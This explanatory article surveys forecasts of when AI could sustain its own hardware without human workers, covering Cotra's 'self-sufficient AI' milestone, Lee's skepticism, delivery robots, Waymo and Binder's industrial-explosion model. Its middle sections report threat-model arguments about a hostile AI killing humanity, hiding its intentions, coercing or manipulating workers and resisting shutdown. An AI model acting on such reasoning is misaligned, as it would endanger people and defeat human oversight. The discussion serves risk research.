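# Could robots replace the people who keep AI hardware running?

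## The manual work behind AI, and what doing without people would mean

Artificial intelligence runs on hardware that wears out, and people repair it by hand. A chatbot's answer comes from chips in a data center, which draws power from a grid. Factories make the chips from mined raw materials. The chips, data centers, grid, factories and mines make up AI's compute infrastructure, and technicians, electricians and miners work throughout it.

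People who study the risks of advanced AI ask whether robots could take over that work, because the answer affects how long an AI would need human beings, however good it became at work done on a computer. Their answers differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, thought it more likely than not that the need would end within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave a median guess of fifty years.

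### One chip and what stands behind it

An AI chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), sits on a tray in a server. The server stands in a rack with others like it, and cables carry power and data in and out. Nearly all the electricity the chip draws turns into heat, which fans or pumped liquid must carry away before the chip overheats and shuts down. Companies hire people to deal with loose cables and failed boards. One job advertisement, *L1 Data Center Technician*, lists reseating and swapping cables, exchanging whole server trays in GPU supercomputers, and responding promptly to on-call requests. Another, *Data Center Operations Technician*, adds repairing fiber-optic links. The L1 post is open to recent graduates, so people can evidently learn the work fairly quickly, though that doesn't mean a robot can do it.

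The rack needs a power plant, and a grid of lines, switches and transformers connects the two. A typical manual job on the grid is replacing a cracked insulator on a power line.

No amount of electricity keeps a chip going for ever, and its replacement comes from a fab, a factory that makes computer chips by etching circuits into thin discs of silicon called wafers. Lee supposes that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that they still need people because now and then a machine breaks and somebody has to fix it, on the night shift as well as by day. (He adds that he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.)

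The wafers are made from mined quartz, and mines also supply the copper and other metals in chips, cables and generators. Mine mechanics do jobs such as patching torn conveyor belts. Lee's main point about mines is that repairs have to happen on site. If a needed material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there when the machinery stops.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, objected that she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. A fab needs tools from other factories, a power plant needs spare parts, and everything needs transport. Robots would lengthen the supply chain, since a robot that repairs servers has motors and batteries that some other machine would have to build and repair.

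### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra defined the question more precisely in a post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had grown tired of the debate over whether artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had already arrived. People use the term in many ways. Here, as is common, it means an AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely. Such an AI might still be unable to do physical work, such as changing a fuse.

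Cotra proposed a different milestone, self-sufficient AI. Her definition covers a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them: the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The set is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died.

That definition contains three demands, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

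The most urgent task is to keep existing machines running. Cotra compares it to the way a living body continually repairs itself, because robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips just to keep the AIs powered. This work would begin as soon as a cable came loose or a coolant line got blocked after the last technician left.

Machines also have to be replaced as they wear out. Cotra treats maintenance and replacement as one fight against decay, but they require different things. A warehouse full of spare servers and transformers could keep a data center running for some years without a fab or mine. Once the spares ran out, the AIs would need the whole chip supply chain, from mines to fabs. An AI population that lasted a decade on stored parts would therefore fail Cotra's definition, because it includes the word "indefinitely".

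To expand, Cotra says, AIs could at first fit more copies of themselves on the same hardware by compressing themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient. Once those savings ran out, growth would require mining more quartz, making more wafers and chips, and building new data centers and power sources. Over a longer span, she adds, AIs would have to find substitutes for scarce fuels and raw materials, adapt to heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. She expects this to require science well beyond what humans now have.

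Cotra herself calls self-sufficiency a pretty late milestone, but it may not need to be quite so late. Requiring growth is stricter than necessary if the question is whether AIs could survive without people. An AI population that could maintain and replace its hardware but never expand it would still outlast humanity.

### Why capability alone does not pass the test

Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires the robots to be in place already. An AI that could run a power plant through robots would not qualify if people were still running the plants. If everyone died, it would have to design, build and send out the robots it lacked while the grid was failing. Cotra allows that it might find an ingenious way to survive, but that possibility isn't enough to meet her definition.

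Cotra's idea differs from a similar one by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. According to Coinlive, Buterin would call an AI general if it could carry on civilization independently after all humans had vanished and someone had loaded it into a robot body. His definition assumes the AI has a body, whereas Cotra asks whether enough robot bodies exist in the right places.

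She accepts this complication because she expects deployment to follow capability closely. As soon as AIs can handle every step of their own production, she expects AI companies, fabs and the makers of fab equipment to race to automate, because automation will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry does not sell a heavily regulated consumer product, its culture favors new technology, and AI companies could buy or build the parts of the supply chain that lag behind. She thinks anyone who expects slower adoption really disagrees with her about the future, and that a good forecasting question should reveal that disagreement.

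The drawback is that her forecast now combines two predictions, one about what robots will be able to do and one about how fast owners of mines and power plants will buy them. Someone could agree with Cotra on robotics and still expect a much later date. But deployment can be checked by anyone with access to a fab, who can count who repairs what, whereas nobody can test what would happen if all humans died. Even so, Cotra expects an unclear period in which robots do most of the work, people still do occasional odd tasks, and nobody can be sure how replaceable those people are.

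### How many people an AI population still needs

Because that period is unclear, a gradual measure would be useful. Cotra and Lee discuss measuring how many people an AI population of a given size still needs and how much expertise those people must have.

AI could take over the knowledge that manual work requires while people still do the physical labor. Cotra imagines people without special training wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

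Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would still be needed. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could one day do nearly all the physical work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more people, because a machine may do 99 percent of a job and still need a person on the spot for the remaining 1 percent. Such jobs are scattered across the world, in mines, in forests, up telephone poles and in the crawl spaces where technicians connect fiber, so a thousand people in one town could not cover them. He suggests tens of millions, but says he does not really know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

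Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not dispute this. She would like a detailed map of the whole chain, which she does not have, showing which tasks people do and which machines do, so that someone could track the number as it shrinks. Any such map would first have to settle Collier's problem of where to stop counting, such as whether to include the cook at the Chilean mine, because the total depends heavily on that choice.

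The number of workers an AI would need matters for security as well as forecasting. An AI that needed a million cooperative workers would need something like a functioning society. Cotra argues that once it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

### Why anyone asks

Some researchers worry that a future AI with goals at odds with ours might try to kill everyone. Cotra observes that an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would also end itself, because the machines it runs on would soon stop. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note that invites funding applications for work on the subject, concludes that progress in robotics helps to show how close AI systems are to being able to seize control and keep it. According to the note, most ways for an AI to do physical harm currently depend on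 people, and the most dangerous acts need several people to cooperate.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, started from a skeptical position and reached a related conclusion. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, he explains that his team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change, and found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and be able to keep operating without human support. It would need that last ability because some people would survive the initial attack, for instance in isolated communities, and the AI would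 have to continue through the collapse of society to kill them.

Cotra's argument gives an AI a motive to hold back, so it applies only to an AI that plans ahead and cares about continuing to run. A reckless system might destroy what it depends on without taking that into account. Vermeer's argument concerns ability, so it also applies to the reckless system, which would shut down with the job half done.

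Neither argument implies that AIs' dependence on people guarantees safety. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks for them. She warns against waiting until AIs are self-sufficient before adopting safeguards. An AI might also manipulate or coerce people into building what it lacked.

The question also matters for an economic reason, even if no AI is hostile. If robots could replace most skilled labor, factories could build more factories with few workers, and the supply of labor would no longer limit industrial growth as it always has. The note on robotics credits this idea, the "industrial explosion", to the researchers Davidson and Hadshar.

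### Kinds of robot, and some vocabulary

The machines that might do this work vary widely. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a robot broadly as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them.

An industrial robot is typically an arm, fixed in one place, that repeats programmed motions in a workplace engineers have prepared for it. Familiar examples are the arms that weld car bodies, though ISO's definition also includes arms on moving platforms. The technology is mature. According to the *Press Releases* (2026) of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), 5 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year.

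A mobile robot moves around on wheels, legs, rotors or propellers, with or without an arm. Examples include a wheeled box that delivers lunches across a campus and a drone that inspects power lines. The IFR's closest figure to a count is almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. This is only a rough guide because the federation classifies these machines by use rather than by build.

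A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person and is designed to work in places and with tools built for people, among ladders, door handles and screwdrivers. The definition in a draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), is stricter and includes travelling on legs, so a human-like torso on a wheeled base would not qualify. A humanoid that walks is also a mobile robot, so the two categories overlap. In the debate with Lee, Cotra put humanoid production at thousands or tens of thousands of units and conceded that the robots were not very useful yet. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, humanoids must match the speed, energy use and maintenance costs of conventional automation before they can compete with it.

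Four further terms describe how well a robot does a job.

*Autonomy* is the share of a task that a robot completes without a person controlling or rescuing it. If a robot swaps a hundred server trays and a technician has to free a jammed tray during five of the swaps, the robot's autonomy is 95 percent. Each rescue is called an *intervention* and requires a person within reach.

*Teleoperation* means that a person controls a robot from a distance, as when a bomb-disposal officer steers a machine toward a suspicious package. The person avoids the danger but still does the work, so a teleoperated repair counts as human labor. A video of a robot at work can mislead viewers about this unless its makers disclose whether a person was controlling the robot.

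*Dexterity* is the ability to handle objects with controlled force and fine movement, especially with the hands. Lee's example is using exactly the right amount of force to pick something up without crushing it.

*Transfer* is a robot's success with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training. A robot that has learned to unplug cables from one maker's servers shows transfer if it can do the same on another maker's, where the latch is on the other side. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judge robots on transfer, reliability, speed and cost. They caution that a robot may do a task well in a demonstration but fail at it in real use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that robots struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places that have not been arranged for them, with self-driving vehicles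 as the notable exception. A row of identical racks is much more structured than a mine or a power line after a storm.

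## The case that AI will need human hands for decades

Lee would not be surprised if AI systems were intelligent enough within ten years to run everything they depend on, but he doubts they would have the bodies to do it. When he and Cotra debated the question in June 2026, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never arrives. He acknowledged that these estimates rest on a strong intuition. He has learned from years of reporting on self-driving cars and sidewalk robots that physical technology takes longer than people expect.

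In Lee's forecast, someone first has to build a humanoid with all the abilities of a human body, and he doesn't think anyone is close. He allows another ten to twenty years to get from that prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. Even if a laboratory finished the prototype tomorrow, this second stage alone would take at least as long as Cotra's whole decade.

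Lee allows that robots may never replace human hands, because the human body may depend on a kind of technology that steel and plastic cannot imitate. Airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. A worn motor also can't heal itself as a cut finger does. Lee isn't committed to this idea, and he thinks enough smart AIs would probably find a solution, though it might take them decades.

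### A delivery robot that worked but spread slowly

Lee's main example is the delivery robot made by Starship Technologies, a company founded in Estonia. The robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour and bring people lunch. When Lee tried them at George Mason University in Virginia, one brought him a donut without any trouble.

In the debate, Lee recalled writing that these robots were about to be everywhere. His forecast was more cautious in *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results*, a Full Stack Economics article that seems to date from 2022, since Starship was then about to make its four-millionth delivery. He expected the robots to reach many more campuses within a couple of years and to be widely used elsewhere within a decade or two, so part of that forecast can't be judged yet.

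Even so, growth has been slow. Starship's fleet almost tripled in the two years before Lee's article, from 700 robots to 2,000, but four years later Starship Technologies (2026) counted just over 3,000. Running totals on the company's website imply about 1.8 million deliveries in 2022, 1.6 million in 2023 and 1.3 million in 2024, before a jump to 2.5 million in 2025. In 2019 the company planned to be on 100 college campuses within two years, according to the food technology site The Spoon, but it never reached that number.

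In June 2026 Starship stopped operating on American campuses. It had been serving 60 of them with 1,200 robots, or 40 percent of its fleet, according to CampusIDNews' *Starship robots exit higher ed*. It moved those robots to grocery delivery, partly because new ones are expensive and take time to build. A rival called Avride replaced Starship at George Mason in August and planned to reach more than 25 campuses by the end of September, according to Woolsey (2026), *New brand of delivery robots takes over George Mason University's Fairfax campus*.

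Lee suspects the delay came from some mixture of thin profits, human maintenance work and the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to fix. Starship also needed permits, maps, local staff and agreements with restaurants for each new campus. Navigation does not explain the delay. Starship's early robots could cross a road on their own only half the time, and MIT Technology Review reported that the company employed 100 remote operators to help them. But by the time of Lee's article, Starship told him, its robots made well over 100,000 crossings a day, the vast majority without human permission.

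It is unclear how much of this applies to the machinery behind AI. Collier pointed out that the financial reasons to automate a chip factory seem much stronger than the reasons to automate lunch. Lee was not sure, because he doubted that a fab would run dramatically faster without its workers. Starship's recent results also complicate his example. The company claims that a robot delivers groceries for $3 to $4 less than a courier and that its robots make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland. In late 2025, according to estonia.ee, it was aiming for 12,000 robots by 2027. If it gets close to that number, it will seem that Starship spent several years in the wrong market.

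### The last 1 percent of a job

Lee's point about the last 1 percent of a job would hold even if robots spread quickly. People would stay employed more because the remaining work is scattered than because of how much is left.

Suppose a thousand mines and substations each need a person for one hour in every hundred, to do work that no machine can. If the sites were side by side, ten people could cover them all. But if they are hours apart and a fault stops production until someone arrives, each site needs its own person, or several to cover nights. Better machines that cut the need to one hour in a thousand would remove nine-tenths of the human work but perhaps none of the jobs, because each site would still need someone nearby in case of a fault.

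Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a small version of the same problem, because its cars cannot drive off if a passenger leaves a door open. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) describes an offer to a food courier in Atlanta of $6.25 to go and close a door, plus $5 when the job was done. Drivers in Los Angeles have reported getting as much as $24. The arrangement works because cities are full of people with phones who can use the money, whereas a remote mine has no couriers nearby.

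But engineers can also design such jobs away. According to Euronews (2026), Waymo expects future vehicles to have automated doors. That should work for a chore that is common and always the same, but it works less well for unplanned events such as power cuts, which AIs would face often if they had lost their human helpers. When a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes stopped to request confirmation. So many requests came at once that the replies were late, and some cars had to be towed.

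### Why owners might stop at 99 percent

Even if a humanoid could do the last 1 percent too, Lee argues that few owners would have a reason to buy one. For most tasks, a simpler robot already exists that can do 90 percent of the work and is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair. A person carries the box of parts to the robot, so it doesn't need legs.

The economic case for humanoids weakens as simpler machines improve. If those machines cut a factory's workforce from a hundred people to one, a humanoid can save the owner only the last person's wages. The owner would do better to keep that person and build more factories on the same pattern. Production could then grow enormously while still depending on people. Lee expects people and robots to remain complements. Ryan Julian, a researcher who worked at DeepMind on robot foundation models (control models trained on broad data and then adapted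 to particular robots), also considers full replacement of labor far less likely than people and robots working together, according to ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*.

The argument depends on the last worker being easy to hire. Collier observed that American efforts to build fabs keep running into a shortage of trained workers. Where that happens, replacing the last worker is worth much more than a salary, because it allows another factory to open. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but questioned whether the shortage was of hands or of the unwritten expertise of Taiwanese technicians, which a robot would also lack.

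### An AI could not be sure without trying

Owners who stop at 99 percent would also leave an AI with a knowledge problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a scenario in which losing a conflict with a powerful AI is as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues, as Cotra does, that such an AI would doom itself too. Its graphics processors would last only about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence.

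AI Impacts grants that a very intelligent AI might work out how to run all of this by itself, but argues that the AI could be confident only after testing every step. Otherwise, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Good robot hands would greatly reduce the risk but not remove it, since even most people, whose hands are physically capable of any manual trade, still have to learn the trade.

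The AI could try to practice first, but people would notice. Even if it could hide its intentions, a working fab or a private electricity grid would be much harder to hide. It could instead persuade or force the existing experts to keep working until it had learned what they know, but then it would need the cooperation of many people in many countries.

One reader commented that the post never considers the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways to soften it. The complaint has some merit. An AI would only need to be confident that it could make new chips before the old ones wore out. With nobody else using electricity or spare parts, stockpiles would last longer than they do now. The AI would then have some years to start making chips, with a risk of failure rather than a certainty, and an AI that expected people to shut it down might accept that risk. The post's argument also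 has the same limit as Cotra's, since it assumes an AI with long-term goals.

I think a bigger weakness is that the AI may not have to run the tests. If companies automate mines, power plants and fabs for profit, they will do the testing themselves, in public, and fix whatever goes wrong. The argument from AI Impacts therefore depends on Lee's argument that as long as owners find it cheaper to keep a person for the last 1 percent, nobody will try running the whole chain without people.

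### Is self-driving a barrier or a slow start?

Lee recalls that ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, and people tried to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent, but nobody succeeded. That improvement would require errors to become a hundred times rarer. If each taxi ride were one case, a company giving half a million rides a week would go from 5,000 failures a week to 50.

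Waymo then grew quickly. It went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, as Claire Yubin Oh reported for Sherwood News, so weekly rides doubled about every seven months. It now operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

Waymo's latest figures are less impressive. In November 2026 it was still reporting "over half a million" trips a week, though at its earlier rate of growth it would have passed a million. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, believes the true number has risen, because the distance the cars drive each week grew by about half between the second quarter and late November. But it thinks Waymo is very unlikely to reach its goal of a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Waymo, 2025). Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in November. Stumpf, in *Waymo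 Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the fleet will grow much faster, but even 20,000 cars would leave most taxis with drivers.

The software also still fails in rare situations. On November 11, California barred Waymo from driving on freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The company had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May, but the problems recurred. Waymo has also had trouble with flooded streets and stopped school buses. Its crash rate per million miles is nevertheless falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

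On balance this looks like a slow start followed by growth. Lee drew much the same lesson in 2022, when he warned against treating the slow progress of self-driving as proof that the technology was fundamentally flawed. He thought it took time to validate and expand a service. That can explain a delay of ten or twenty years, but hardly one of fifty. Some of this delay would not apply to AI hardware, since a robot that makes mistakes in a locked server hall doesn't endanger pedestrians.

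Still, a boom in rides is weak evidence that Waymo's cars can manage without people. Waymo could grow before it had solved the rare cases because a stranded taxi can wait for someone to fetch it. It could carry every taxi passenger in America and still fail Cotra's test if the cars needed people to tow them. Settling the matter would require knowing how often a person has to step in, which ride counts don't measure.

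Cotra instead thinks the main bottleneck in self-driving was cognitive, and she leans toward the same view of humanoids. The cars themselves already worked well but lacked software that could drive them. If humanoids are similar, factories are already producing usable bodies by the thousand, and better control software would make all of them more useful at once. The remaining question would be how many the AIs needed. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* similarly attributes the robots' limitations to a lack of physical intuition rather than to inadequate hardware.

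Lee agrees that self-driving was mostly a software problem, but he doesn't accept that humanoid robots are too. He thinks their hands are much cruder than ours and their bodies wear out too soon. Collier brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that robots have the sensors even to record what human touch involves. The comparison with cars therefore helps Cotra's case only if today's robot bodies are nearly good enough, which is what she and Lee disagree about.

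### What would change Lee's mind

To decide whether to move to an earlier date, Lee will watch how many humanoids companies make, what the robots can do and, above all, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. If production rose rapidly, he would conclude he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

Lee concedes that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. If so, robots would not need to match the human hand, as long as there were enough of them and they kept working.

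Impressive demonstrations should count for less. In the newsletter Understanding AI, Lee acknowledges that humanoids are improving fast and mentions robots from the Chinese company Unitree performing martial arts at a televised gala in February 2026. But Lee regards dancing and similar feats as fairly easy for robots, and a stage routine doesn't show how much a robot costs to repair after a month of shifts.

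He calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine" for his forecast. If robotics advances rapidly while companies build few humanoids, he will conclude that simpler machines still need people to finish the work. If employers start using humanoids for a growing share of jobs, he thinks that share could reach 100 percent after a decade or so.

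## The case that robots could take over within about ten years

Lee's median date for self-sufficient AI is in the 2070s. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that it might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She wrote that if a plague killed every human in the first quarter of 2036, the remaining AIs could probably survive and grow for centuries. She guessed that many people who think AGI has already arrived would find this crazy.

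Ajeya Cotra's date depends much more on how intelligent AI becomes than on how good today's robots are, as another of her forecasts from the same month shows. She gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026. The main route she could see began with an AI better than the world's leading expert in every field, to which she gave a 5 percent chance. That AI would then work out how to run everything it needed with the 10,000 or so humanoids that companies were building and any other machinery it could adapt. From these two estimates, she seems to have thought that such an AI, once it existed, would have perhaps an even chance of becoming self-sufficient within months.

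### Why better minds might be enough

In the debate with Lee, Cotra said she based her ten-year forecast on expecting AI to become far more intelligent in general while companies automate physical work alongside software. She used both expectations to answer Lee's thought experiment, in which everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of technicians know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

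Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AIs on much of this tacit knowledge, since replacing the technician is profitable. They would use reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Cotra added that without such training, a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error is more practical on some machines than on others, because ruining a few wafers does little harm, while ruining the only transformer that feeds the AI's data center would cut off its power.

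Collier had asked who would bother to automate the thousands of obscure suppliers behind a chip. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do it, and she bases this on the history of software. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with a separate method for each. Companies then automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, because they trained models on a very broad range of text. If robots follow the same path, nobody will need to design a special machine for each small supplier.

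She also thinks the money is available. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, can supply. Rental prices support her view. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50 percent after December 2025, although much better chips were on sale. Cotra expects adoption to lag by no more than a couple of years, partly because earlier AI systems should have automated much of the supply chain by then, so owners can quickly fit the newest ones into factories that already run on AI.

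The evidence that AI is becoming more intelligent is strong for software. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he means AI so useful for writing software that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

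Wiblin points out that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result automatically, as with code, and that the same models still struggle to manage a small shop. He also cites a rule of thumb from METR that when a model has a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. A company can give that last third to its staff, but an AI running power plants on its own could not.

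### Breaking physical work into tasks

Cotra gives a date but doesn't list the jobs that robots would have to do. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to list them. He makes his argument briefly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) and at length in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series on the forum LessWrong. In the fifth part, from July 2026, he considers whether people with AGI would know what machines to build in place of workers. Binder assumes AGI and doesn't predict when it will come, saying that nobody knows whether it will be 2030 or 2050.

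Binder first argues that an AI able to do all remote work could also operate robots. Surgeons and drone pilots already work through machines at a distance, so in his view controlling a machine is itself remote work. People can usually operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months. Binder adds that operators have handled radioactive material through mechanical arms since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. Fast, delicate control of force is more difficult because large models are too slow to make each small correction, but he expects smaller, faster models to handle it. A grasp takes only a second or two, so a fleet of robots could practice grasping an enormous number of times.

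He then works out which jobs matter, using the US government's input-output tables for 2017. These record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and companion tables record the equipment each one uses. Suppose people consume nothing and the economy reinvests everything it makes. Its output then has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry. A gives the materials and services each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the equipment it must replace because of wear, and K the equipment it needs in order to produce at all. The growth rate is g. Before solving the equation, Binder replaces the workers in each industry with computing power and, for physical jobs, with robots at $30,000 apiece. The largest possible g tells him how fast this economy could grow, and the matching x tells him what it would consist of.

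*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that output could double about once a year, but its mix of industries is more useful for the question of human labor. Construction rises from 4.7 percent of output to 19.5 percent, and machinery from 1.1 percent to 17.1 percent. The calculation leaves out waiters, teachers and babysitters because they aren't needed for robots and chips. The tables partly solve Collier's problem of where the AI supply chain stops, since they trace every purchase back through the industries behind it. But the economy Binder models is built to grow as fast as possible, so it is much larger than one that only had to keep its AIs running.

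The price of robots also matters little in this calculation. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock at human speed would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, and pay for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of human speed, it would still take less than six months. If robots and computing power both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in 2.1 years instead of 1.2. The case could therefore still hold if robots wore out somewhat too soon, as Lee worries they will, as long as machines could remove the broken ones and repair or replace them.

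Binder analyzed the tasks using O*NET, an American database that describes what people in each occupation do. He split the occupations his economy needs into activities, weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it, and sorted the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

| Kind of work | Share of labor | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a computer | about 53% | Nothing, or an AI without a body |
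| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and AI control |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8% | Fixed sensors, drones and walking robots |
| Manual work in factories | about 16% | Robot arms and wheeled carriers |
| Manual work in the field | about 11% | Mobile machines with arms |
| Manual maintenance and repair | about 6% | Roughly humanoid robots, and redesigned equipment |

The last three rows make up the 33 percent of labor that needs hands. Factories account for half of it, field work for 32 percent, and maintenance and repair for 18 percent. Maintenance and repair is therefore about 6 percent of all the labor in this economy (18 percent of 33 percent).

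Most of the computer work is record-keeping, paperwork and coordination, and it is less likely to require a degree than the average American job. Binder expects machine operation to be simple for an AGI too. He thinks Waymo expands slowly because it has to map each new city and adapt its software, which a driver with human intelligence wouldn't need to do. If he is right, the slow spread of robotaxis is weak evidence of how quickly robots would spread after AGI.

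### Factories and building sites

Industrial robots have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, but they can't adapt to unexpected events, and planning their motions costs several times as much as the arm. Factories have therefore automated only high-volume jobs with almost no variation. Binder argues that most of the planning cost would disappear if an AGI controlled the robots. A process that failed once in a thousand runs would no longer need a person standing by, because the AI could notice the fault and direct the arm to correct it.

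People still do the factory jobs that vary too much for fixed programs, such as picking parts out of a bin. Binder looks at recordings of people teleoperating robots to find out whether existing machines are physically capable of these jobs. If a person can do a job through a simple gripper, the gripper is good enough and the robot lacks only the control to do it. The recordings contain few examples of tool use or heavy work, but factories already have special machines for driving screws, taping bundles and joining wires. People mostly feed and position the parts, which is much coarser work.

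Building sites are less predictable, but Binder thinks most of the manual work there is coarse. Machines already dig the trenches, pump the concrete and lift the steel. People connect buried pipes, tie reinforcing bars and bolt beams together. He imagines a small demolition robot with interchangeable tools, or a lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket. He says nobody sells a general construction robot because building one has made no sense without a controller intelligent enough to run it.

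This is the least supported part of the argument. Binder says a rigorous study would grade every construction task on a scale from already demonstrated to truly hard, and that he has not done this. He is confident because the work generally involves large pieces, moderate precision and force that the machine supplies.

### Repair, and how redesign would shrink it

Repair is harder because breakdowns vary. A technician has to work out what is wrong and reach the fault, often by getting past equipment that wasn't designed to be taken apart. Binder finds it encouraging that much of this work is thinking, which an AGI could do by assumption. That leaves open whether a robot could physically reach the fault and fix it.

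Binder is fairly optimistic that roughly humanoid bodies could do most of the work, though his own test gives him less support here. Teleoperated humanoids have done light housework, slowly and clumsily, but have not shown that they can free a seized bolt. He attributes this to companies' choice to build robots for homes, where safety matters more than strength, and he regards making a stronger, tougher body as ordinary engineering.

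He also argues that engineers can remove much of the difficulty by changing the equipment. With prefabrication, workers or robots build and test a power room in a factory and deliver it as one unit, instead of wiring it on site. Maintenance can rely on repair by replacement, in which a robot swaps out a whole failed module, a simpler job than fixing it in a cramped space. Another machine then mends the old module on a bench or scraps it. Airlines and data centers already replace whole modules instead of repairing them in place.

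New equipment could make the work even easier for robots. Guide pins would let a robot join two modules without aligning them by touch. With connectors made for machines, like those used in undersea construction, it wouldn't have to handle small plugs. If cables ran where a robot could reach them, nobody would have to thread wire through a conduit.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds another way to reduce repairs: building cheaper things that don't last as long. When an economy doubles every year, a pump built to last forty years ties up steel that could have gone into more factories, so it makes more sense to build one that lasts a few years and then throw it away. But this only suits an economy with plenty of factories. AIs that had just lost their human workers and were short of spare parts would be better off with the forty-year pump.

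Diego Galar, a professor who writes about maintenance, agrees that redesign is necessary, but he says in Maintworld's *The Last Technician* that the industry has barely started. Robots now regularly inspect industrial equipment but rarely repair it. Galar attributes this mainly to small flaws in the equipment rather than to a lack of dexterity. Technicians constantly make up for these flaws, such as a part that lines up only if someone nudges it or a change that nobody recorded, but robots get stuck on them. International discussion is also behind, since a maintainability standard updated in 2025 still assumes that the maintainer is a person.

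Galar doubts that any amount of AI could fully compensate for equipment designed around people. Binder assumes AGI, which weakens that objection, since an AI as resourceful as a technician could also notice an unrecorded change and adapt. The objection still partly stands, because technicians learn some of what they know by touch. Galar doesn't say how many repairs fail for this reason.

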